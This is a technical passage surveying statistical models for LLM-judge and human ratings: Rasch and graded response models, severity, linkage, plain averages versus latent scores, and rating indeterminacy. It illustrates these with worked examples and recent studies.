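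LLM judges can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 of them score 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1000, and the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Yet the judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only correlations would have thought them interchangeable. Severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the LLM judges as among trained human graders. Sunkavalli also tried having each judge score 30 to 100 essays that already had human scores, then adjusting for the difference. This removed most of the error that calibration could remove, but not the judges' disagreements over particular essays.

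A single adjustment per grader works when the grader is equally strict across the whole scale. Separate thresholds can also model a grader who gives 3s and 4s like everyone else but almost never gives a 5.

### The graded response model

The psychologist Fumiko Samejima published the graded response model in 1969 for scoring tests. Students answer exam questions, called items, and each item has its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong students from weak ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats AI outputs as the students and several wordings of an LLM judge's prompt as the items.

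Their derivation starts from an impression Z, which equals the output's quality θ plus an error:

Z = θ + ε.

The error follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution but leads to a simpler formula. The error's spread is proportional to 1/α, where α is the discrimination, so when α is large the impression stays close to the true quality.

The judge gives a rating of k or higher when the impression reaches βₖ, the threshold at which rating k begins. That happens when the error is at least βₖ − θ, and the logistic curve gives the probability directly:

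P(k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

The probability of a rating of exactly k is the probability of k or higher minus the probability of k + 1 or higher. An output whose quality equals βₖ has a 50% chance of being rated at least k, and α determines how steeply that chance rises with quality.

This is almost the same model as the one with loadings in the previous section, in different units. Dividing a threshold by the loading λ converts it from the impression scale to the quality scale, and the discrimination α is about 1.7 × λ/√(1 − λ²). The strict grader above has a discrimination of about 2.3 and thresholds on the quality scale of 0.63 for 4 stars and 1.88 for 5 stars. An output with a quality of 0.63 has a 50% chance of getting at least 4 stars from the strict grader and a 94% chance from the lenient one.

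Choi and colleagues tested seven LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, chatbot replies and generated images. Each judge rated every output under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own discrimination and thresholds, but all four shared one θ per output. They then checked whether the range of quality that a rating covers stayed similar across versions, accepting a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.10. They also checked marginal reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, accepting values of 0.70 or more.

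No judge passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but for coherence its coefficient of variation was 0.29. Ratings of images were the most sensitive to wording, with coefficients from 0.16 to 1.32. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to wording. Reliability also depended on the rating scale. For the naturalness of chatbot replies, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

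Choi and colleagues go too far in describing θ as an intrinsic property of the output. All four versions of the prompt go to the same judge, so θ will include that judge's tastes as well as the output's quality. The image results show that ratings can be reliable without being valid. Reliability for images was between 0.80 and 0.96, among the highest in the study, but the correlation between the judges' ratings and people's was close to zero. For text, that correlation was between 0.2 and 0.5.

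Replacing the prompt versions with different graders makes θ a shared quality again and gives each grader a separate discrimination and set of thresholds. The model then has many parameters to estimate. Each grader with a five-star form needs four thresholds and a discrimination, and the data must contain enough ratings in each category to estimate them. Choi and colleagues point out that if a judge only gives 3, 4 or 5 stars, the model can estimate only two thresholds for that judge instead of four.

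### The many-facet Rasch model

A more economical model describes each grader mainly by severity. It builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, whose model for right-or-wrong answers makes the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended the model to graders and rating scales:

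log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ.

The left side compares the chance of rating k with the chance of rating k − 1. On the right, θ is the output's quality, and δ is the difficulty of the question on the form, included because a high mark for factual accuracy may be harder to earn than one for fluency. Here ρ is the grader's severity, though it stood for a correlation in the previous section. The threshold τₖ marks the step from k − 1 to k.

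Suppose a form has three categories, poor, fair and good, with δ equal to 0 and thresholds of −1 and 1. For an output with a quality of 1 and a grader with a severity of 0, the log-odds of fair over poor are 1 − (−1) = 2, so fair is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as poor. The log-odds of good over fair are 1 − 1 = 0, so those two are equally likely. Since the three probabilities add up to 100%, they are about 6%, 47% and 47%.

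A grader with a severity of 1 would rate the same output poor, fair or good with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. An output with a quality of 0 would get the same probabilities from the first grader. One unit of severity cancels one unit of quality, so once we know a grader's severity, we can add it back.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted this version of the model, in which all graders share the same thresholds, to ratings of 1,600 news summaries, once for eight people and once for 17 LLM judges. Each panel's latent scores separated good summaries from bad ones, with a reliability of 0.86 for the people and 0.95 for the judges. But the correlation between the two panels' scores was only 0.37, rising to 0.69 for just the three expert graders and the seven largest LLM judges. Differences in severity can't explain the low correlation,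 because the model had already adjusted for them, so the two panels must have been rating different things.

Sharing thresholds also means that a strict grader is equally strict at every step. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish relax this assumption by giving each grader j a separate set of thresholds, τⱼₖ, alongside the severity ρⱼ. The model can then represent centrality, a preference for the middle of the scale.

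In the three-category example, a grader might have thresholds of −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. For the output with a quality of 1, the chance of "fair" then rises from 47% to 71%, and the chance of "good" falls from 47% to 26%. For an output with a quality of −1, the chances are 71% for "fair" and 26% for "poor". If we code the categories as 1, 2 and 3, this grader's average ratings of the two outputs differ by 0.45, compared with 0.81 for the grader with the narrower thresholds. Unlike severity, which moves all of a grader's ratings in one direction, centrality pulls them together and makes real differences in quality harder to see.

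Thresholds that are far apart therefore indicate centrality, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure by the standard deviation of each grader's thresholds. (In one place their paper links centrality to thresholds that are close together, but that contradicts the formula.) A high value is a reason to review a grader's work, but it does not prove centrality, because a threshold next to a category that the grader has used only a few times is poorly estimated and may look extreme by chance.

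| Model | What can differ between graders | Numbers per grader on a five-star form |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch, shared thresholds | severity | 1 |
| Many-facet Rasch, grader-specific thresholds | severity and the spacing of the thresholds | 4 |
| Graded response model | thresholds and discrimination | 5 |

The second row has four numbers instead of five because severity is the average of the thresholds, so only three thresholds can vary freely once severity is set.

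In a Rasch model, such as the one in Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study, a threshold is the point where ratings k and k − 1 are equally likely. This is different from the point where a rating of k or higher becomes more likely than not.

### Linkage

All of these corrections depend on which graders rated which answers. Suppose Ana and Ben give 50 chatbot answers an average of 4.2 stars, while Cara and Dev give 50 different answers an average of 3.6. Either the second batch is worse or Cara and Dev are stricter, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The model subtracts severity from quality, so we could add 1 to the quality of every answer in the second batch and 1 to the severity of both Cara and Dev without changing any of the log-odds or the fit to the data.

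More ratings of the same kind won't help. If Cara and Dev recruited ten colleagues to rate only the second batch, we would learn a lot about which of its answers are best, but nothing about how they compare with answers in the first. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five graders per output and stress that the graders must also overlap across outputs.

The two batches can be compared if Ben also rates some of the second batch. Those ratings show how strict Cara and Dev are compared with Ben, and Ben's ratings of the first batch already show how strict Ben is compared with Ana. All four graders are then on one scale. If Ben rates only ten of the second batch's answers, however, the error from relying on so few ratings affects every comparison between the batches.

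A team can also assign answers to the two pairs of graders at random. The batches should then have about the same average quality, so the team can attribute most of the gap to the graders. With 50 answers in each batch, the difference in average quality would still have a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations.

Software does not always warn about missing linkage. A Bayesian program starts from prior assumptions, for instance that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It will use them to place the batches on a common scale and print a score for all 100 answers. The rankings within each batch come from the ratings, but the comparison between the batches comes from the prior.

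An LLM judge can link two batches well because it can rate every output cheaply, but only if the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found a shift in severity in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1000. If the provider updates the judge between the two batches, the update will look like a change in quality. It is safest to treat each version as a separate grader and have both score a common set of outputs. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

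### The dispute over discrimination

The many-facet Rasch model has no discrimination term, so it assumes that all graders separate good outputs from bad ones equally sharply. Its supporters regard this as its main strength. If one grader rates two outputs, n and m, on the same question, the difference between their log-odds is

(θₙ − δ − ρ − τₖ) − (θₘ − δ − ρ − τₖ) = θₙ − θₘ.

The comparison between the two outputs does not depend on the grader or the question, a property that the Rasch school calls invariance. Equal discrimination also means that, when every grader rates everything, the raw total of an output's ratings contains all the information the ratings give about its quality, which is relevant to the case for plain averages.

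If we multiply the right-hand side by a discrimination that varies between graders, the difference becomes αⱼ(θₙ − θₘ) and depends on who is grading. Severity also loses its simple meaning, because the stricter of two graders may now depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose two graders mark answers pass or fail, both with a threshold of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. The first passes 88% of answers with a quality of 1 and 12% of those with a quality of −1. The second passes 62% and 38%, and so is stricter with the good answers and more lenient with the bad ones.

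The Rasch school therefore insists that the data must fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that its followers treat a poor fit as information about the graders, the questions or the quality being measured, not as a reason to choose a more flexible model. A developer who takes this view would rewrite a misfitting question or merge its categories, and would retrain or replace a misfitting grader.

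Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, argue that it may be unrealistic to assume all graders are equally consistent. Their model gives each grader a discrimination parameter as well as separate thresholds. Choi and colleagues rejected the Rasch-type model for the same reason, since an LLM judge may be more sensitive to quality under one prompt than under another.

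The Florida data support giving each grader separate thresholds. Patz and colleagues estimated how widely each grader's ratings scattered around the rating a perfectly accurate grader would have given. Among seven trained graders on three of the questions, the spread ranged from 0.05 to 0.72 categories. But these estimates can change substantially with the set of ratings used. One of the two most consistent graders had a spread of 0.05 in that analysis and 0.37 when Patz and colleagues used all the ratings.

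The choice of weights can change scores considerably. With the weights from the previous section, a grader with a loading of 0.8 counts 4.7 times as much as one with a loading of 0.4. If the first grader's impression of an answer is one standard deviation above average and the second grader's is one standard deviation below, these weights give the answer a clearly positive score, while equal weights would give it zero.

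The Rasch position is good advice before a project starts, when a developer can still change the questions and the graders. Rewriting a vague question or replacing an erratic LLM judge is easy then, and better than a statistical correction later. Once the grading is finished and only the ratings remain, treating a careless grader like a careful one throws away information. Flexible weights carry their own risk, since they also give more weight to graders who share a bias.

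A compromise is to let graders differ but pull each one's estimates towards the group average, most strongly for those with few ratings. This requires enough graders to estimate what is typical of the group. Mignemi and colleagues consider it feasible for large pools, but recommend estimating each grader separately for a panel of about five.

### When extra ratings stop adding information

The many-facet model treats every rating as independent evidence about θ. This causes problems when θ describes a student or an AI system instead of a single piece of work. Suppose 100 graders rate one answer from a chatbot. We would learn almost exactly how good that answer is, but little about how good the chatbot is, because its next answer might be much worse. But if θ is the chatbot's ability, the model treats the 100 ratings like ratings of 100 different answers. Patz and colleagues show that the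 model's standard errors for θ shrink towards zero as graders are added, even if the student never answers another question.

Their hierarchical rater model inserts a step in between. Each answer has an "ideal rating", the one that a perfectly accurate and consistent grader would give. The student's ability and the question's difficulty determine how likely each ideal rating is, and graders then report the ideal rating with some error. If the ideal rating is ξ, the chance that a grader reports k is proportional to

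exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²).

Here φ is the grader's bias, which is negative for strict graders, and ψ is the spread mentioned above. The least consistent of the seven Florida graders had a bias of −0.25 and a spread of 0.72. If an answer deserved a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, this grader would give it a 3 only 52% of the time, a 2 in 32% of cases and a 4 in 12%. A grader with a spread of 0.06 would almost always give it a 3.

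In the hierarchical model, more graders help only to estimate an answer's ideal rating. Once that rating is known, further ratings of the answer add no information about the student. In a simulation by Patz and colleagues with three graders and five questions, the 95% interval for a typical student was 1.26 units wide under the many-facet model and 2.18 under the hierarchical model. The data were generated from the hierarchical model, so its wider interval was bound to be the right one, but the comparison suggests how overconfident the simpler many-facet model can be.

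The hierarchical model also fitted the real Florida ratings far better than the many-facet model did. But it also lets graders differ in consistency, which the many-facet model doesn't, so some of the improvement may come from modeling discrimination rather than from separate thresholds.

For five Florida students, Patz and colleagues report intervals averaging 2.47 units wide with three questions and two ratings per answer. Increasing the number of questions to 11 reduced the average to 1.71. Tripling the ratings to six per answer then reduced it only to 1.69, and for two of the five students the interval became wider, possibly because the additional graders disagreed about their work. A developer comparing two chatbots should usually spend extra money on more prompts rather than more ratings of the same answers. A second rating can still be worthwhile if each answer would otherwise have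 only one. In simulations by Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022), double ratings reduced the damage that graders' errors did to ability estimates. The hierarchical model also consistently outperformed a model that left graders out.

Linacre's *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* raises two objections to the hierarchical model. The first is technical. The model can place a very lenient grader's most likely rating above the top of the scale, and it handles such cases badly. The second, more important objection is that whether extra ratings add information depends on the graders' role. They do if graders are independent experts who each bring a different view of the work, and in that case the many-facet model is appropriate. Extra ratings add nothing if graders are supposed to act as scoring machines that all produce the same correct rating. Linacre concedes that real graders are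 usually told to be both.

Five ratings from one LLM judge shouldn't count as ratings from five graders. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough for a judge to reproduce its own scores well, with a dependability of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Averaging more calls made the scores more stable but no more accurate, because a judge that is too strict is too strict every time.

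## The case for plain averages

Developers can often have every grader rate every output on the same form, which is cheap with LLM judges. Strict and lenient graders then rate the same outputs, and people who favour plain averages argue that latent scores add very little in that case. Some of their best evidence comes from the latent-variable models themselves.

### Why the total is enough in a Rasch model

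In the many-facet Rasch model with separate thresholds for each grader, grader j's log-odds of giving rating k instead of k − 1 are θ − δ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ. If we number the categories from 0 and add up these log-odds for every step from 0 to k, the θs come to kθ. Call the sum of the remaining terms −Cⱼₖ. It depends on the question and the grader, but not on the output. The chance that grader j gives rating k is then

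exp(kθ − Cⱼₖ) / Zⱼ(θ),

where Zⱼ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model treats the graders' errors as independent, so we can multiply these chances together. If an output's ratings add up to R, the probability of that whole set of ratings is

exp(Rθ) × exp(−C) / Z(θ).

Here C is the sum of the Cⱼₖ terms for the ratings given, and Z(θ) is the product of the graders' Zⱼ(θ).

Two outputs with the same total may have different values of C, but C doesn't depend on θ. It changes the probability by the same factor at every level of quality, so it doesn't affect the estimate of θ. If one output has a higher total, R′, its probability is the other's multiplied by a constant and by exp((R′ − R)θ). The exponential factor grows with θ, so the output with the higher total always gets the higher latent score. The latent scores therefore rank the outputs in the same order as the totals and the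 averages, which are the totals divided by the number of graders.

Statisticians call such a total sufficient, because it contains all the information in the ratings about θ. A 5 and a 3 give the same latent score as two 4s from the same graders, even if the grader who gave the 5 almost never gives 5s. The proof assumes that every output has the same graders, since otherwise Z(θ) would differ between outputs. It also assumes that all graders have equal discrimination. When discrimination differs, as in the earlier table of three pass/fail graders, outputs with two passes can have different latent scores.

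The total is still useful when discrimination varies. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) draw on a 1988 proof about pass/fail marks in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*. The proof assumes one hidden quality, independent errors, and a chance of passing that never falls as quality rises. Under these conditions, outputs with more passes are better on average, and a larger share of them exceed any quality level we choose. The proof does not extend to ratings with more than two categories, but in simulations the ordering errors were minor and mostly between neighbouring totals.

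This result applies to groups of outputs with the same total, so it may not hold for individual outputs. Suppose one grader has a loading of 0.95 and two others have loadings of 0.3, all with thresholds at 0. An output that only the first grader passes is probably above average in quality, while one that only the other two pass is probably below average, even though it has more passes.

Analysts have to estimate the loadings, and errors in the estimates can cancel the benefit of weighting. Sijtsma and colleagues simulated pass/fail data with unequal discrimination and compared how well the totals and the estimated latent scores correlated with the true values. The totals often did better, and the latent scores were never far ahead. When the simulated response curves departed from the shape the model assumed, the totals often did much better. The latent scores in this test were weighted maximum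 likelihood estimates, which can be extreme when there are few ratings. The averages over possible qualities described earlier are less prone to this, so they might have done better.

### Five or more categories

In Harshvardhan and Ranjan's simulations, ordinary correlations were only slightly too low when graders used five categories evenly. This also hardly affects the graders' relative weights, because each correlation shrinks by a similar proportion. With thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, correlations of 0.50 or less shrink by about 9%. For the three graders with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, using ordinary correlations would change the ratio of their weights only from 1:0.62:0.42 to 1:0.66:0.46.

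Jones (2021), in a commentary, cites research from 1983 for the view that linear regression loses little when a scale has five or more levels, but warns that more recent work has found serious errors. How graders use the categories matters more than how many there are. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had crowdworkers rate news summaries from 1 to 7. Coherence ratings were well spread out, but most repetition ratings were 7s because few summaries contained repetition. When ratings cluster at one end, ordinary and polychoric correlations can differ greatly, as in Olsson's attitude data.

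### Fewer choices, fewer failures

To calculate a latent score, an analyst must choose a distribution for the errors, which parameters may vary between graders, an estimation method and a scoring rule. Each choice can change the scores. The software may also fail to converge, meaning that it never settles on a best set of values. An analyst can always calculate an average, and anyone with the ratings can check it. Averaging also involves some choices, such as how to number the categories, but these are easy to see and dispute.

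Averages can also be very reliable when the aim is to compare systems, not individual outputs. Steen and Markert collected 1,500 ratings of coherence from 60 people, covering the output of four summarisation systems and a set of human-written summaries. Agreement on individual summaries was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. They repeatedly split the ratings into halves that shared no graders or documents, and calculated each system's average in each half. The averages in the two halves had a mean correlation of 0.96. For repetition, the mean correlation was 0.95, even though many of those ratings were 7s.

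These correlations come from only five sets of summaries, some of them far apart in quality. The design also helped, because each grader rated all five summaries of the same documents and a strict grader therefore lowered every system's average. The result still shows that poor agreement on single outputs is not enough reason to abandon averages.

Steen and Markert warn mainly that researchers often test the significance of the difference between two averages as if every rating were independent, although one grader may have supplied dozens of them. In their simulations, this produced false positives up to eight times as often as it should have. One remedy is a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between graders and between documents. Another is to design the study so that the ratings can be averaged into independent groups before testing, which requires no latent scores.

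### Standardising each grader

When graders differ in strictness, a common fix is to standardise their ratings before averaging them. We subtract the grader's mean from each rating and divide by the grader's standard deviation:

z = (rating − grader's mean) / grader's standard deviation.

Each grader's ratings can be standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, did this for years with ratings from 0 to 100.

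The method relies on all graders having seen outputs of about the same quality. Suppose Eli and Fay have identical standards, so their raw ratings need no adjustment. Eli gets three good answers and gives them 3, 4 and 5 stars, while Fay gets three poor ones and gives them 1, 2 and 3. Standardising turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. Eli's 3-star answer now scores −1 and Fay's scores 1, although the two are equally good. Even Fay's 2-star answer, at 0, outranks Eli's 3-star one.

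A milder imbalance shrinks real differences. Suppose Eli and Fay both give every answer from chatbot X 4 stars and every answer from chatbot Y 2 stars. If each of them rates 50 answers from each chatbot, the standardised averages are 2 points apart. If Eli instead rates 80 from X and 20 from Y, and Fay does the opposite, the gap falls to 1.6. Eli's mean is higher because Eli saw better answers, but standardising corrects for it as if Eli were more lenient.

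When every grader rates every output, subtracting each grader's mean doesn't change the ranking. Dividing by each grader's standard deviation can change it, because this gives more influence to graders who use a narrow range. That is useful if they have clear opinions but avoid the ends of the scale, and harmful if they can't tell the outputs apart. A grader who gives 99 answers 4 stars and accidentally gives one answer 5 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the accidental 5 becomes a score of 9.9. If all 100 ratings were 4s, the formula would divide by zero.

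*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that standardising doesn't correct for unequal steps between ratings either. If a grader sees a bigger jump from 1 to 2 than from 2 to 3, the three standardised ratings will still be equally spaced.

### False findings and lost power

In 2018, Liddell and Kruschke surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as plain numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversals, in which the group with the lower hidden mean gets the higher average rating.

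A reversal can occur when one system is less consistent than another. Suppose graders use the thresholds from the earlier star example, −1.5, −0.8, 0 and 1. Their impressions average 1 for chatbot A's answers, with a standard deviation of 2, and 0.6 for chatbot B's, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average stars | Hidden mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
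| Chatbot A | 11% | 8% | 12% | 19% | 50% | 3.90 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot B | 0% | 0% | 11% | 67% | 21% | 4.09 | 0.6 |

A has the higher hidden mean, but B has the higher average. A's best answers are far above the top threshold but still get only 5 stars, while its bad answers lower its average. If A's hidden mean were 0.6, the same as B's, its average would be 3.65, and a large enough study would report a difference in mean quality where none exists. Collecting more ratings would only bring the averages closer to these misleading values. Liddell and Kruschke likewise found that averaging several ordinal measurements does not solve the problem.

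Defenders of averages can reasonably reply that nobody observed how far A's best answers were above the top threshold, so A's lead depends on assuming a normal curve. A developer might also sensibly prefer B, because A gets one star for about one answer in nine.

*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing for stochastic dominance to see whether a comparison of averages is safe. One system dominates another if, for every category, its share of ratings above that category is at least as large. The dominant system has the higher average however we space the labels, as long as we keep their order, because an average equals the lowest label plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step times the share of ratings above it. Neither chatbot in the table dominates, since A has more 5s but also more 1s. If the two had the same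 spread and the same thresholds, the one with the higher hidden mean would always dominate, and the averages would rank them correctly.

The other main objection is that averages waste data. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human evaluations in language research from 2019 and found that 69% of the experiments tested 100 or fewer items. Its power analysis treated ratings as interval data. Howcroft and Rieser redid the analysis in 2021 with threshold models, which they fitted to six sets of real ratings and used to simulate new experiments. The threshold model was always more likely than the linear one to detect a real difference between two systems. It did about as well with 50 items as the linear model with 100.

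Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from threshold models, so the threshold model, unlike the linear model, had the right assumptions. Every difference they simulated was real, so the experiment can't show whether the threshold model produces more false alarms. The doubling of efficiency is best read as what a team could gain if the threshold model is correct. Howcroft and Rieser also accept that a simpler analysis may be enough when the differences between systems are large.

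Liddell and Kruschke's argument has since spread. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, repeats the warning about lost statistical power. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) cites their work and argues for ordinal models in human–computer interaction.

### A comparison on real ratings

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) analysed the same ratings both ways in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. Fifteen counselling experts and four LLM judges rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which AI models played both counsellor and client. They used a nine-category scale, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The counsellor, GPT-4-turbo, had only a minimal prompt in some sessions and a structured one in others.

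The main analysis treated the ratings as numbers. On four of the five criteria, the experts rated the structured prompt higher by 0.83 to 1.11 points. On the fifth, how well the counsellor handled the client's arguments against changing, the gap was 0.33 points (p = 0.051), just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance.

The ordinal models gave the same direction as the main analysis for all five differences, but the fifth became significant. For empathy, the main analysis found no significant evidence that the gap between the experts and the LLM judges depended on the counsellor's setup (p = 0.115), but the ordinal analysis did (p = 0.012).

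We would expect this if ordinal models are better at detecting real effects, but the fifth criterion is weak evidence for that because the experts barely agreed on it, with a reliability of 0.03 for a single expert. Kiuchi and colleagues compared each expert's ratings of sessions with the same client, which they consider the most direct check on the comparison between prompts. The gap was 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.73. A developer choosing a prompt would have made the same choice with either type of model.

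The study also shows that a more complex model can need more data than is available. When Kiuchi and colleagues added one more source of variation to their linear model, the 162 expert ratings per criterion were too few to estimate it properly for three of the five criteria.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have a similar debate about questionnaires, where adding up the answers is standard. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that a sum is itself a latent-variable model that forces every question to have the same loading and error variance. On this view, anyone who uses a sum should show that these restrictions fit the data.

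Their main example uses the results of 301 students on six short tests from a 1939 study. Two students had the same total, 28. In a one-factor model where the loadings could differ, one scored 1.43, well above average, and the other scored −0.88, well below it.

Keith Widaman and William Revelle replied that using a sum does not require equal loadings. We can add up ratings from good and bad graders without assuming they are equally good, and we can still estimate how reliable the total is. Only the claim that equal weights are best requires equal loadings and equal error variances. The exchange became heated, and *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time* accuses McNeish of misrepresenting what Widaman and Revelle had written.

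Sijtsma and colleagues defended sums in 2024, using the ordering results described above. They add that a sum can be useful without measuring any hidden variable, as a stock market index is, if it predicts something people care about. McNeish (2025), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, reports no major disagreement with their paper and focuses on its practical implications. The remaining dispute is therefore largely about how carefully researchers should check a scale before adding up its answers.

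The example of the two students is weaker than it looks. McNeish and Wolf also found that the one-factor model fitted the data badly, because three of the tests measured verbal skill and the other three measured speed. The verbal tests had loadings of about 0.8 and the speed tests had loadings of about 0.2, so the model's score for "cognitive ability" was mostly a verbal score. The student who scored 1.43 was good at the verbal tests, and the one who scored −0.88 was good at the speed tests. When McNeish and Wolf scored the two skills separately, plain sums shared 99% of their variance with the factor scores for verbal skill and 96% for speed.

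If three graders cared mainly about accuracy and three about warmth, a one-factor score could lean heavily toward one of those qualities, while an average would weight them equally.

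## The case against a single quality score

Counting accuracy and warmth equally is still a decision about how much each one matters, and a developer can't tell from the ratings whether it is the right decision. Some researchers therefore object to any single score, however it is calculated. They make three separate arguments: an output may deserve more than one rating, graders may want different things, and quality may be a set of attributes with no common cause.

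### More than one correct rating

A grader asked whether a chatbot's reply, "Great plan, genius," is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable without knowing how friendly the conversation has been, but most forms allow only one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that many items have no single correct rating, so agreement with a single "gold" label is a poor test of an LLM judge. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this rating indeterminacy. It can come from missing context, a vague definition of the property being rated, or real disagreement between people.

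In their framework, the ratings that a grader would accept after reading carefully form the grader's response set. Let r list the share of graders who hold each possible set. Graders sometimes slip and report the wrong set, with probabilities given by a matrix E. If the form then forces them to pick one option from the set, a second matrix, F, gives the probability of each pick. The shares of graders who tick each option are

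O = F(Er).

An evaluator sees only O. When there are more possible response sets than options on the form, infinitely many values of r produce the same O.

Suppose 100 graders judge the sarcastic reply, and 40 tick "toxic" while 60 tick "not toxic". If none of them would have accepted the other rating, 40% of graders consider "toxic" a reasonable rating. But if 30% of those who ticked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the figure is 40 + 18, or 58%. A developer who removes any reply that at least half the graders could reasonably call toxic would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. More graders wouldn't help, because the form doesn't record whether a grader would have accepted the other rating.

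Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity, with nine commercial LLMs as judges. The judges rated the items with only one choice allowed and with several allowed. They differed widely in which option they chose when they accepted more than one. The earlier version of the paper reports that when a judge's single choice for a summary's fluency was negative, the probability that it would also have accepted the positive option ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

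*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* chose the best judge by various measures of agreement with people, then tested how well it filtered outputs and estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by measures based on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In one illustration, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under forced choice.

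The 31% is a worst case, and it depends partly on simulation. The human ratings in these datasets were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets across the range of behaviour they had measured in the LLM judges. They also assumed that everyone with the same response set for an item picks from it in the same way. We don't know how large the effect would be with people's real response sets. But forced choices can't reveal those sets, and that doesn't depend on the simulation.

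The remedies take fairly little effort. A form can include a "maybe" option and tell graders exactly when to use it. If forced choices have already been collected, graders can give both kinds of rating on about 100 items, which was enough to recover most of the benefit in the experiments. When there are only two options, ticking every reasonable one may be easier than choosing between them, though it probably takes longer on a form with many categories.

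How much of this indeterminacy threatens a latent score depends on its source. A grader who would accept either 3 or 4 stars probably has an impression near the threshold between them. The threshold model can handle this by treating the response as one interval that covers both categories. But if a story deserves 5 stars as satire and 1 star as a sincere opinion, a grader may accept either rating but reject 3. No single interval contains 1 and 5 but excludes 3, and an average of 3 would be a rating nobody accepts.

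Clearer instructions can settle some of these cases. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators judged whether AI images were culturally appropriate. They agreed on 88% of the images of braille notetakers but only 64% of the images of guide canes, which some blind people use. Clearer wording could probably have resolved some of the disagreements across the study. It would help less with whether a cane's pattern was "too decorative", because two people can fully understand the form and still disagree.

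### Graders who want different things

Suppose half the graders like long answers and half like short ones. They rate three answers to the same question on a scale where 0 is acceptable.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Medium | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Short | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The medium answer has the highest average, although neither group ranks it first. It may be a sensible compromise if the developer has to send everyone the same answer. But a developer who can let users choose the length could give each group an answer it rates at +2, and the averages don't show this. The long answer also has the same average as one that everybody finds merely acceptable.

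The winner also depends on the mix of graders recruited. If group 1 makes up a share p of the graders, the long answer's average is 4p − 2, and it overtakes the medium answer when p is above 62.5%. The short answer wins when p is below 37.5%. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines this problem with real pools of annotators and finds wide disagreement about individual items, which small leaderboards can hide.

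Latent-variable models don't solve the problem. Both groups' ratings have the same mean, so there is no difference in severity to correct, and different thresholds can't explain opposite rankings. A many-facet Rasch model would rank the answers the same way as their average ratings, because every grader rates every answer. The two groups' ratings of these three answers have a correlation of −0.96. If a larger set of outputs showed the same pattern, a one-factor model with free loadings would give one group positive loadings and the other negative ones. Its "quality" score would then measure length, and whether the long or the short answer came first would depend on the software's arbitrary choice of sign.

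Perspectivism treats disagreement between raters as information to keep rather than noise to remove. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys perspectivist models for language tasks. Because some disagreement is noise, the case for perspectivism is strongest when the same raters repeatedly disagree in the same direction.

### Quality as a composite

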